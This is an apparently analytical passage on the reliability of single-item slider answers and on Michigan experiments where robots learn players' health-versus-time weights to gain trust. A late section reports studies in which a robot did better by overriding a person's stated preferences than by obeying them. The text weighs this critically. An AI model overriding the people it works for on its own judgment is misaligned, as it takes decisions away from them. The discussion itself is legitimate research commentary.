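Cronbach's alpha is undefined for a single question, because its first factor is 1/0 and its second is 0. Atkinson and Lennox (2006) point out in *Extending basic principles of measurement models to the design and validation*, a paper on patient questionnaires, that the model behind a single question sets the error to zero, and that information about the real error usually has to come from earlier studies. The Michigan researchers also assume zero error when they treat the player's slider answer as the exact weight in scoring a mission.

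One way to estimate the error is to ask each person the question twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability if nobody changes their mind or repeats an answer from memory. With a longer gap, people are less likely to remember their first answer but more likely to have changed their mind.

Wanous and Reichers proposed another method in *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure* (1996). It compares the single question with a longer scale that is meant to measure the same thing, and uses the standard formula for how errors weaken a correlation:

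measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the question × reliability of the scale)

If the question and the scale really do measure the same thing, the true correlation is 1. The formula then gives

reliability of the question = (measured correlation)²/reliability of the scale

For example, designers might write five questions about health and time with a combined reliability of 0.85, and find that the slider correlates at 0.7 with the total. The slider's reliability would then be at least 0.49/0.85, or 0.58. If the true correlation were 0.9 rather than 1, the same data would imply a reliability of 0.71.

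Wanous and Reichers applied the method to single questions about job satisfaction and about taking part in decisions at work, and got an average minimum reliability of 0.57. A later study, *Single-Item Reliability*, used data from 323,262 students in 10,682 classes. The same method gave 0.64, while factor analysis, which is based on how much a question has in common with related ones, gave 0.88. Estimates were higher for class averages than for individual students (0.82 against 0.70). The individual figure is the relevant one for a robot, because it advises one player at a time.

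The study gives 0.70 as a reasonable minimum reliability for individuals, but that may not hold for a slider about injuries and delays. Reliability also depends on who answers. If the errors stay the same size but players' answers vary less, a reliability of 0.70 can easily fall below 0.50. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (Goos, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examined scales that many laboratories had used in replications of psychology experiments. Some scales passed the paper's statistical checks, but rarely in every laboratory.

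### From an answer of 70 to a threshold

The next figures are an illustration, because Bhat and Shi don't report a reliability for their slider. Suppose players' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.7. The typical error in one answer is then

20 × √(1 − 0.7) = 11 points

A 95% band extends about 21 points either side of the answer, so an answer of 70 could come from a player whose true value is anywhere from 49 to 91. At the simulation's costs, a player with a weight of 0.70 should deploy the armoured robot when the threat probability is above 43%. At 0.91 the threshold is 10%, and at 0.49 the player should never deploy it, so the answer rules out very little of the advice a robot might give.

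The same error affects the team score. If a mission ends with 60% of health and 20% of time left, a typical slider error of 11 points changes that mission's score by 4.4 points.

A robot can do slightly better by moving the answer towards the average:

best estimate = average + reliability × (answer − average)

If the average answer is 80, the best estimate for a player who answers 70 is 73, with a 95% band from 55 to 91, which puts the threshold between 10% and 82%. These bands assume that errors are equally likely in both directions, which can't be true near the ends of the line. For example, a player who answers 98 has almost no room to overshoot.

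Averaging several answers also reduces the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m answers when each has a reliability of r:

reliability of the average = m × r/(1 + (m − 1) × r)

| Answers averaged | Reliability | 95% band around an average of 70 | Deployment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 49 to 91 | 10% to never |
| 2 | 0.82 | 55 to 85 | 18% to 82% |
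| 3 | 0.88 | 58 to 82 | 22% to 72% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 59 to 81 | 23% to 69% |

At most sites with a moderate threat, a reliability of 0.90 still leaves the robot uncertain whether to recommend deploying, although many researchers would consider that reliability satisfactory.

### How noise hides agreement

Noise also makes stated and revealed weights look less alike than they are. Suppose their true correlation across players is 0.8, the slider has a reliability of 0.7, and the weights estimated from choices have a reliability of 0.6. The measured correlation would be

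0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.52

This is in the range that Cash and Oppenheimer found for school choices, so their results could reflect a fairly close match between stated and revealed weights, but don't prove one. The weights that Chen and colleagues estimated from AI responses were much less reliable. Weights from the two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, which gives the full set a reliability of about 0.04 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Even a perfect match with survey answers that had a reliability of 0.7 would appear as a correlation of 0.17.

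Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the measured one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This helps them learn whether people know their own weights, but it doesn't help a robot, which has only the noisy answer. In the example, the slider's correlation with players' true revealed weights is 0.8 × √0.7, or 0.67, and that limits how well a robot can predict those weights from one answer. The correction can also exaggerate agreement if the reliability estimates are too low. If both reliabilities were assumed to be 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.52 would become 1.04, which is impossible.

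### For and against asking one question

According to Fuchs and Diamantopoulos (2009), nearly all textbooks on developing measures focus on scales with several questions. They add that journal reviewers are often said to treat measuring something with a single question as a "fatal error".

Steinberg, Yanagida and colleagues (2024), in *Undergraduates’ workplace learning in health sciences education*, summarise the case for single questions, which is that short questionnaires keep people motivated, leave fewer blanks and avoid annoying people with repetitive questions. A single question is usually acceptable if it covers something concrete, narrow, clearly defined and one-dimensional, or if nobody needs a precise answer. They tested 29 single questions from longer scales on 214 veterinary students, and 27 were reliable enough, but most didn't capture the information in the full scale. *A caveat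 on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales*, which analysed data on the belief that the world is just, likewise supports single questions only for homogeneous concepts.

In *Can a 1-Item Scale for Psychotherapy Outcomes Be Psychometrically Robust?* (2025), Meier criticises a plan to track therapy patients with one question about how well they are getting along emotionally and psychologically. Random errors tend to cancel out across several questions, but when there is only one, a patient who misunderstands it gets a badly wrong score. People also interpret the same words differently. For example, some people describe flu when asked about a recent serious illness, while others describe a heart attack.

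The second objection is more serious for the slider, because differing interpretations can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose half of the error variance in the earlier example comes from how each player habitually reads the question. One player might always compare all of the soldier's health with the whole mission time, while another always compares one injury with one deployment. These errors recur with each answer, so two answers would have a correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.70, but even the average of a hundred answers from one player would have a typical error of nearly 8 points.

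The slider meets some of the conditions for a good single question, since it covers one trade-off and takes little of the players' time. But "saving health" and "saving time" are neither concrete nor clearly defined. Dana could correctly answer 0.44, 0.67 or 0.80, depending on the amounts she has in mind. Atkinson and Lennox see general wording as an advantage because it lets people consider whatever matters in their own lives. That makes sense for a question about overall health, but not for one meant to elicit a weight.

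Naming one injury and one 15-second deployment would make the slider concrete and clearly defined. One answer could then be precise enough to separate players who would almost never deploy from those who almost always would, but it couldn't set a threshold to within a few percentage points.

Meier suggests three minimum checks for a single question, which are easy to adapt to a slider. Answers should stay about the same if nothing happens between them. They should change if something relevant happens, such as the introduction of a slower armoured robot. They should also agree reasonably well with an established measure, such as a set of trade-off questions.

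### Asking people for weights twice

In *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) asked people for weights twice and checked whether both sets led to the same decision. They compared rating each attribute separately with dividing a fixed number of points among the attributes. When they applied the first and second weights to simulated options, the same option won 88% of the time with ratings but only 74% with points. People also preferred the ratings.

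In a follow-up, *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001), the figure was 87% for ratings from 0 to 100, 91% when people gave the most important attribute 100 and rated the others relative to it, and 75% when they gave the least important attribute 10 and worked upwards.

With two objectives, setting a slider is like dividing points between them, which was the less repeatable method in the first study. But some of the difficulty with points probably comes from making several numbers add up to the right total, which a slider does automatically, so the 74% may be too low for the search mission. Designers could also try the most repeatable format by asking, "If health gets 100, what should time get?"

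These percentages depend on both how close the options are and how consistent people are. If Dana's true weight is 0.8 and her answers are typically off by 11 points, two of her answers would lead to the same advice 90% of the time at a site with a 60% threat. At a 30% threat, just above her threshold, the advice would match only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Errors from the slider itself

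Dragging a marker introduces error even when people know exactly what they want to answer. In *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, Angelike and Reips (2026) gave 222 people percentages to mark on a line, so nobody had to form an opinion. People missed by an average of 3.7 points when they dragged a marker and 2.7 points when they clicked on an empty line.

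If these misses are roughly normally distributed, dragging would explain less than a fifth of the error variance in the illustration, and most of the error would come from deciding on an answer. But even a small miss matters near the end of the line. A player who means 90 would accept 9 deployments per injury avoided, but if she misses by 3.7 points, she could appear to accept as few as 6 or as many as 15.

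The marker's starting position may also influence answers. In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, Brucks and Levav found that people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to where it started than people who clicked buttons. The effect appeared only when people dragged the marker past other positions, not when they clicked directly on their answer. In an example from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants rated "I am bossy" on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 3.77 with a slider and 4.02 with buttons, a difference of about 4% of the scale. If a health-against-time slider started in the middle and had the same effect, Dana's 80 would become 76, and her threshold would rise from 25% to 32%. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because every answer would shift the same way.

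Other results on starting positions are mixed. In *Where Should I Start?*, participants using a 101-point slider chose exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 more often when the slider started at that value, but sliders with 21 or 7 points showed no consistent effect. Angelike and Reips found no clear difference between starting on the left, in the middle and on the right. But their participants had a definite number to find, and the starting position may affect someone more when they aren't sure what to answer.

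An empty line that people click on avoids most of these problems. It also distinguishes a considered answer of 50 from an untouched marker. *Where Should I Start?* reports that when sliders had no marker at the start, 101-point scales had more missing answers than 21- or 7-point ones. However, the software for a search mission can require an answer before the mission begins.

Showing people the number they have selected encourages rounding, as Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) found in two large surveys of students at the University of Trento (*Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*). In an experiment for the polling company YouGov, Simas (2024) found that people who typed their answers used even fewer different numbers than people who used a slider, and were less accurate on questions with a correct answer (*Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*). Tick marks also bias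 answers, as Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) showed with 2,000 users and 250,000 trials (*The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*). Rounding matters most for very cautious players. Someone who means 95 has a threshold of 5%, but if she rounds to 90 or 100, the robot will use 11% or 0%.

Phones seem to make placement less accurate. The average miss in Angelike and Reips's study was 4.8 points on smartphones and 3.3 on computers, although only 23 people used a phone. Smartphone users in the Trento surveys were also more sensitive to the starting position, but rounded less. These differences aren't a strong reason to avoid sliders on phones. In *Slider versus Likert scales* (Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues, 2026), 406 people reported their moods and feelings on their phones up to four times a day for three weeks. The sliders, which had no tick marks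 or starting position, were about as reliable as five-point scales, with slightly more careless answers (2.1% against 1.1%).

### Noise or a change of mind?

So far, we have assumed that Dana has one true weight and that her answers sometimes miss it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no such value stored in memory and construct a preference when asked. Earlier, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had found that many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, so which bet they preferred depended on how the question was asked.

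If Dana forms her answer on the spot, recent events and the question's wording can influence it. Two answers may agree only because she saw the same screen both times. A high correlation between them would then show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that she would stand by the weight in a different situation.

Weights can also change for good reasons. The managers who assigned work to people or AI systems changed their trade-off when the stakes rose. Players have less than 38 seconds per site on average, and Bhat and colleagues show them their remaining time and health throughout. A player with three minutes left and ten sites to search has good reason to value a minute more than she did at the start. Even a careful answer given before the mission can't reflect that change.

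Experience has a similar effect between missions. Suppose Dana finishes her first mission with eight minutes to spare and moves the marker from 70 to 80 before the second. She may have learned that time is less scarce than she thought, or the change may be noise. The difference between two answers has a typical error of 11 × √2, or about 15 points, so a single player would have to move the marker by more than 30 points before the robot could reliably distinguish a change of mind from noise.

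Asking several questions each time makes real change easier to detect. In Vollbracht and colleagues' study, about 60% of the variance in answers to each mood slider came from the same people answering differently at different times. But answers to the four mood questions tended to rise and fall together, which random error wouldn't cause, and the questions' combined reliability for measuring changes within a person was 0.90. Researchers can't check for this pattern with a single slider. Steinberg and colleagues therefore consider repeating a question the wrong way to test its reliability when researchers expect what it measures to change.

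Three answers from each player are more useful than two. Noise weakens all three correlations equally, while gradual change weakens the one between the first and third answers most. The sociologist David Heise used this in 1969 to separate the two:

reliability = (correlation of 1st and 2nd × correlation of 2nd and 3rd)/correlation of 1st and 3rd

If neighbouring answers correlate at 0.60 and the first and third correlate at 0.51, the reliability is 0.60²/0.51, or 0.71. Using 0.60 as the reliability would treat some real change as noise.

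Bhat and Shi already have suitable data, because their 54 players set the slider before each of three missions. They haven't published how closely the answers agreed. An analysis would give only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.60 among 54 people, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.75. Heise's formula also assumes that the slider is equally noisy each time, which is doubtful because players give the first answer before they have played. Each player also worked with a different type of robot in each mission, so their experience between answers varied.

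Asking players to set the slider twice before the first mission would give a cleaner estimate of the noise. Players already fill in questionnaires at that point about their personality, their trust in automation and how they make decisions, so they could set the slider once before the questionnaires and once after. They wouldn't have played in between, so most differences between the two answers would be noise. Some players would remember their first answer, though, which could make the noise look smaller than it is.

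### What better answers cost

The next table compares ways to improve on one slider answer, using the same illustrative figures as before. It assumes that each slider or trade-off answer has a reliability of 0.7 with independent errors, and that the robot moves its estimate towards the average. For choices, it assumes costs of 10, a rationality coefficient of 1 and sites where the player is about equally likely to choose either option.

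| What the player answers | Typical error left in the weight | Can reveal a misread question |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | 9 points | No |
| The same slider twice | 7 points | No |
| The same slider three times | 6 points | No |
| Three concrete trade-offs | 6 points | Yes |
| One slider and two choices | 7 points | Yes |

Repeating the slider is the easiest way to check reliability, but it gives the least realistic figures, because a player who sees the same line a few minutes later will often repeat her earlier answer, including any error in it.

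Concrete trade-offs require more thought and are harder to copy. Designers could ask how much delay a player would accept to avoid one injury, two injuries and four injuries. If Dana says 60, 100 and 300 seconds, her answers imply weights of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.83. With three answers from each player, researchers can also measure how consistent those answers are. A player who says 60 seconds every time is probably ignoring the number of injuries, and the robot should give that player's answers less influence.

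A slider answer followed by two choices is about as precise as two independent slider answers, and each choice is quick. Krabbe and coauthors, who compared ways of valuing states of health, note that choosing between two options is simpler than giving a direct rating. Choices can also expose a misunderstanding. If Dana sets the slider to 0.44 because she is weighing full health against the whole mission time, the robot will predict that she deploys only 5% of the time at a site with a 60% threat. With her true weight of 0.8 she would deploy 94% of the time, so her first choice there would probably reveal the misunderstanding.

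This combination seems most worth the effort for a search mission. New players need a few practice sites anyway, and the robot can record what they do there before it starts giving advice.

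## Does an AI that learns a person's weights make a better teammate?

Even a rough estimate of a player's weights could make a robot a better teammate. The Michigan group tested this by having students play three missions of 40 sites, each with a different robot. The non-learner assumed that players shared its fixed weights, the non-adaptive learner inferred players' weights but used them only for prediction, and the adaptive learner adopted the inferred weights as its own.

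### The first twelve students

Bhat and colleagues started in 2023 with 12 engineering students and a uniform prior. The students completed a nine-question trust questionnaire after each mission and gave the adaptive learner clearly higher scores than either of the other robots. They also agreed with its advice more often.

The trust ratings players gave after every site were less conclusive. Averaged over a mission, trust in the adaptive learner was significantly higher than trust in the non-learner (p = 0.044), but not significantly higher than trust in the non-adaptive learner. After the last site, the difference between the two learners had a p-value of 0.057, and the researchers wrote that it could reach significance with the extra data they were collecting. They also concluded that adopting the player's weights improved performance, but the paper reports no measure of performance.

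A later experiment with 24 students used the same design and prior. The papers don't report whether these students include the original 12. If they do, the experiment isn't an independent replication, and adding participants after seeing a borderline result makes a false positive more likely. This risk probably doesn't matter for the main trust results, which were much stronger the second time. The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports the same averages for 24 students, so it adds no independent data.

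### With and without a good starting guess

Bhat and Shi report the experiment with 24 students alongside another with 30. The 30 students played with robots that had the informed prior, which favoured saving health. The table shows the average result for each robot.

| Measure | Informed prior: non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Uniform prior: non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
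|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
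| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team score (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did significantly better on every measure except the team score. Students also felt they performed better with it and found it less frustrating.

With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the learner's small adjustments made it seem unpredictable. Learning could also have made its advice slightly worse, because one mistaken key press can pull the estimate away from a good starting point. Or the difference could be due to chance, since there would be a 30% probability of at least one significant difference if the robots were equally good and the seven measures were independent.

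Students' ratings of a robot may also depend on which robot came before it. The researchers balanced the order with a 3 × 3 Latin square, which has only three orders, so each robot either came first or came right after the same other robot. The adaptive learner may therefore have benefited in the second experiment from following a robot that gave unwelcome advice. Comparing only the first missions would remove this effect but leave just eight students per robot.

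### The robots' fixed weights changed too

Bhat and Shi conclude that adopting a person's weights helps only when the robot has no good prior. But the prior can't be the whole explanation, because trust in the non-learner also differed greatly between the experiments (0.73 and 0.42). The non-learner never estimates the player's weights, so a prior over them can affect it only by setting the non-learner's own weights.

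In the 2023 study, the uniform prior set the fixed weights of the two robots that didn't adapt. Its mean is 0.5, so their health weight was presumably 0.5, and the same is likely for the experiment with 24 students. Bhat and Shi don't give the fixed weights for either experiment. They describe the robot with the informed prior as closely aligned with people from the start, which implies that its fixed weight also leaned towards health.

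Given the simulation's costs, a robot with a weight of 0.5 never recommends deploying. For any player with a higher weight, its advice would therefore fail at all 23 sites with a threat. Under Guo and Yang's illustrative gains and losses, trust would fall from 0.67 to 0.27 by the end of the mission. The students' average rating was 0.33.

A fixed weight that leans towards health would suit far more players. At the same costs, every weight between 0.53 and 0.91 gives the same advice at sites where the threat probability is 10% or 90%. If the drone's scans were as clear in the experiments as in the simulation, a robot with a fixed weight of 0.75 would have advised most players well at most sites. This would explain why the non-learner with the informed prior matched students' choices at 36 of 40 sites.

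Average trust in the adaptive learner was much more stable, at 0.72 with the informed prior and 0.65 with the uniform one, so most of the difference between the experiments came from the robots it was compared with. Adopting a person's weights was much better than using a badly chosen fixed weight, but no better than a well-chosen one.

Two more comparisons would separate the effect of the prior from that of the fixed weight. The first would test an adaptive learner that starts from a uniform prior against a robot with its weight fixed at about 0.75. The second would test an adaptive learner that starts from the informed prior against a robot with its weight fixed at 0.5. If the fixed weights explain the results, the adaptive learner should have a clear advantage only in the second comparison.

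A fixed weight also works well only if players are fairly similar. Bhat and Shi's participants were all students at one university, and most people probably care more about health than time in a mission like this. If half the players had a weight of 0.3 and half had 0.9, a robot using the average of 0.6 would recommend deploying when the threat was above 67%. The first group would never want to deploy, and the second would want to deploy whenever the threat was above 11%. Bhat and Shi expect that learning individual weights could still help in tasks where people's priorities are more evenly balanced.

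### More agreement, but not clearly a better result

With the uniform prior, students agreed with the adaptive learner at about seven more sites than with the non-learner, but the team score rose by only 5.7 points. For a player who set the slider to 0.75, deploying at a site with a threat adds 3.5 points, because it saves 5% of health and uses 1% of the time. The gain in team score is therefore less than two such deployments would add.

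This fits the explanation in Bhat and colleagues' chapter. They think the information on the screen was usually enough for students to make their own decisions, so students acted much the same with every robot. If so, the adaptive learner's advice matched more of their choices only because the advice had changed. That robot may have been more pleasant to work with yet made the team no more effective. A harder test would give the robot information that players need.

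High trust alone is not evidence of good performance. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated teams with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance, while teams recovering from a loss of trust had the lowest trust and the highest productivity. A player might similarly trust a robot that adopts her weights because it shares her priorities, and then follow it even when it misjudges a threat.

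The University of Michigan's press release about the study, *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, states that team performance improved. The paper claims only that performance stayed the same, but the data are too imprecise to show even that. The statistics for the experiment with the informed prior imply that one student's scores with two different robots typically differed by about 16 points. If the same was true with the uniform prior, the 95% confidence interval for the adaptive learner's gain of 5.7 points runs from about −1 to 12.5, so the learner could have made no difference or improved the score by a quarter. An experiment would need about 60 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

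### The slider answer inside the score

Error in the student's slider answer also affects the team score. In the earlier illustration, a typical error changed a mission's score by 4.4 points, so a student's scores for two equally good missions would typically differ by about 6 points. The error would account for only about 15% of the variance in the differences between robots, so removing it would help a little but wouldn't make the result clear.

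Changes in a student's stated weights that depend on the robot are more worrying, because averaging over students doesn't remove them. A student who suffers many injuries with one robot might raise her weight on health from 0.7 to 0.8 before the next mission. If that mission ends with 60% of health and 20% of time left, the new weight alone adds 4 points to her score, and the increase would be wrongly attributed to the second robot.

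Because the score uses different units, a robot can also lose points for giving exactly the advice a player wants. At a site with a 15% threat, a robot with Dana's weight of 0.8 advises her to walk in. If she also sets the slider to 0.8, the expected loss in score is 0.6 points for walking in and 0.2 for deploying. Over ten such sites, following the robot's advice would lose an expected 4 points more than deploying.

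Researchers could report remaining health and time separately, which the Michigan papers don't do. Scoring missions with the weight the robot inferred would be circular, because the adaptive learner pursues that same weight. A better option is to show each player the results of her missions in pairs, without naming the robots, and ask which she prefers. For example, Dana could choose between 60% health with five minutes left and 45% health with eight minutes left, and researchers wouldn't need to convert her answer into a weight.

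### Sharing weights and sharing behaviour

"Alignment" in these experiments means that the robot optimises the weights it has inferred, but the papers don't report how close those weights were to the students' own. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests that could help. They are meant to measure how well a person understands a robot's reward function, since someone teaching a robot needs to know what it has learned.

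The first two tests ask about the objectives directly. People either describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, or pick the relevant objectives from a list and give them weights. Researchers turn the answers into a list of objectives and of pairwise rankings, such as "health above time", and compare it with the robot's:

overlap = items on both lists/items on either list

The list for a robot that uses only health and time, and ranks health higher, has two objectives and one ranking. If Dana thinks the robot also tries to spare the armoured robot, her list has three objectives and three rankings. If she ranks health above time, the two lists share three of six items, for a score of 0.5. The formula ignores the size of the weights, so someone who thinks the robot's health weight is 0.55 gets a perfect score even if the true weight is 0.95.

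The other two tests are about behaviour. In one, people choose between possible courses of action, and the score is the share of choices that are correct under the robot's reward function. In the other, they demonstrate what they think the robot would consider the best behaviour:

demonstration score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the demonstration)/best possible reward

This formula needs adjusting for the search mission, where all rewards are negative. If the best possible mission has a reward of −10 and Dana's has −15, her score is 1.5, which is higher than the 1 she would get for a perfect demonstration. Adding a constant to make the rewards positive solves this, but the score then depends on the constant. Dana's score is 0.83 if the constant is 40 and 0.94 if it is 100.

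Sanneman and Shah proposed adding the first two scores together and the last two together. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) then tested the measures with human participants and used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain why scores rise and fall together. She also found two components: feature alignment, which is how similar the person's objectives and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment, which is how similar their behaviour is.

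In the search mission, the distance between two weights is a poor guide to whether they lead to the same decisions. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 lead to the same decisions, while weights of 0.8 and 0.9 lead to different ones at every site with a threat between 11% and 25%. A player who reads too much into the scan could disagree with the robot's advice even if their weights were identical.

The number of agreements in the Michigan experiments comes closest to measuring policy alignment. But students saw the advice before they chose, so the count also includes cases where they followed the robot. Having players choose first would avoid this. Another option is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the score that some practitioners saw while adjusting weights for Lunar Lander. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to check whether a reward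 function ranks examples of behaviour as a person does. Players could rank a few complete missions, and researchers could check whether the robot's weights give the same order.

Measuring understanding also suggests that the robot could explain its own weights instead of adopting the player's. Participants in the Michigan missions didn't know which robot they had, so advice based on different priorities could easily have looked like incompetence. A screen could show that the robot gives an injury no more weight than a deployment. Such explanations should probably be simple, because complete information about a reward function increased people's workload in Sanneman's experiments.

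### Studies since 2024

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a field study of the three-robot comparison. The Michigan group has since studied weights that change during a mission. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) used an online study to learn how people's weights depend on the state of the mission. In simulation, a robot with these changing weights achieved higher trust and better team performance than one with constant weights, especially when missions covered a wider range of states. The researchers set the risk levels so that the two robots would behave differently. The result is encouraging for players who care more about time when little is left, but it still needs to be tested with people.

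The closest recent experiment with human participants is Smith and Zhang's experiment with pursuit games, in the collection by Alon and colleagues. When the robot had the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk, teams with a cautious person took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer, so the mistake pushed each team away from what the person wanted. But the experiment compared correct with incorrect predictions and didn't test whether a robot should adopt its partner's attitude.

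Some evidence also comes from a driving study by Natarajan and colleagues, cited by Bhat and colleagues, in which people trusted automated vehicles more if the vehicles continually adapted their driving style to the user's preferences. But a passenger's comfort is largely a matter of taste, which makes it an easy case for adaptation.

### When the robot should keep its own weights

A robot can adopt someone's weights without copying their decisions. If Dana deploys at a 15% threat because she overestimates the danger, a robot that serves her priorities should still advise walking in, and show her how often a threat was present after earlier scans of 15%.

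Bhat and Shi describe simulations by Milli and colleagues (2017) that support this distinction. When a simulated person made mistakes, a robot did better by acting on its estimate of what the person wanted than by obeying every order. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a study of teams in which the robot could override people's preferences. Performance was better when the robot adapted to how cooperative the person was than when it simply obeyed. But both findings depend on the robot being right about the task or the person, so a robot with a poor estimate of Dana's weights has no good reason to overrule her.

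Even a perfectly measured weight may be the wrong one to use if the decision harms other people. Suppose someone is waiting to be rescued in the town and loses 10 points of health for every minute of delay. A 15-second deployment takes 2.5 points from that person, while walking in unprotected risks 5 points of the soldier's health. If both people's health counts equally, and nothing else matters, deploying is right only above a threat of 50%. Dana's own threshold is 25%, so a robot that adopted her weight would also deploy at threats between 25% and 50%, where the delay harms the other person more than deploying helps the soldier on average. Telling Dana about the other person might change her weight, but the robot's designers shouldn't depend on it.

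Bhat and Shi's example of a rehabilitation robot is different because the patient bears both the pain of exercise and the effects of a slow recovery. That is a strong reason for the robot to adopt her weights, within limits her therapist considers safe, though the reason is weaker if she has misunderstood how much the exercise will help.

A robot that keeps its own weights can still earn trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a model that lets a robot account for its teammate's trust. According to Bhat and Shi, the robot arm in that study moved easy objects first and harder ones once trust was high. This approach makes sense when a person doubts the robot's competence, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who understands the robot's priorities and rejects them.

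A team with several people may have no single set of weights for the robot to adopt. If Dana's weight is 0.8 and Leo's is 0.3, the average is 0.55, so the robot would recommend deploying only above a threat of 82%. The robot could instead average how many deployments each would accept to avoid an injury. Dana would accept 4 and Leo about 0.4, so the average is 2.2 and the threshold is 45%. The two players count equally in both methods, but at a site with a 60% threat, the robot would recommend deploying only under the second.

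In the Michigan model, neither compromise would keep both players' trust, because whenever there is a threat, any advice counts as a success for one and a failure for the other. If only one of them enters each building, the robot could use that person's weight for that site, though the delay still affects the other. If they go in together, they need to agree on a threshold before the mission, and the robot can help by showing how many injuries and minutes to expect from each threshold.
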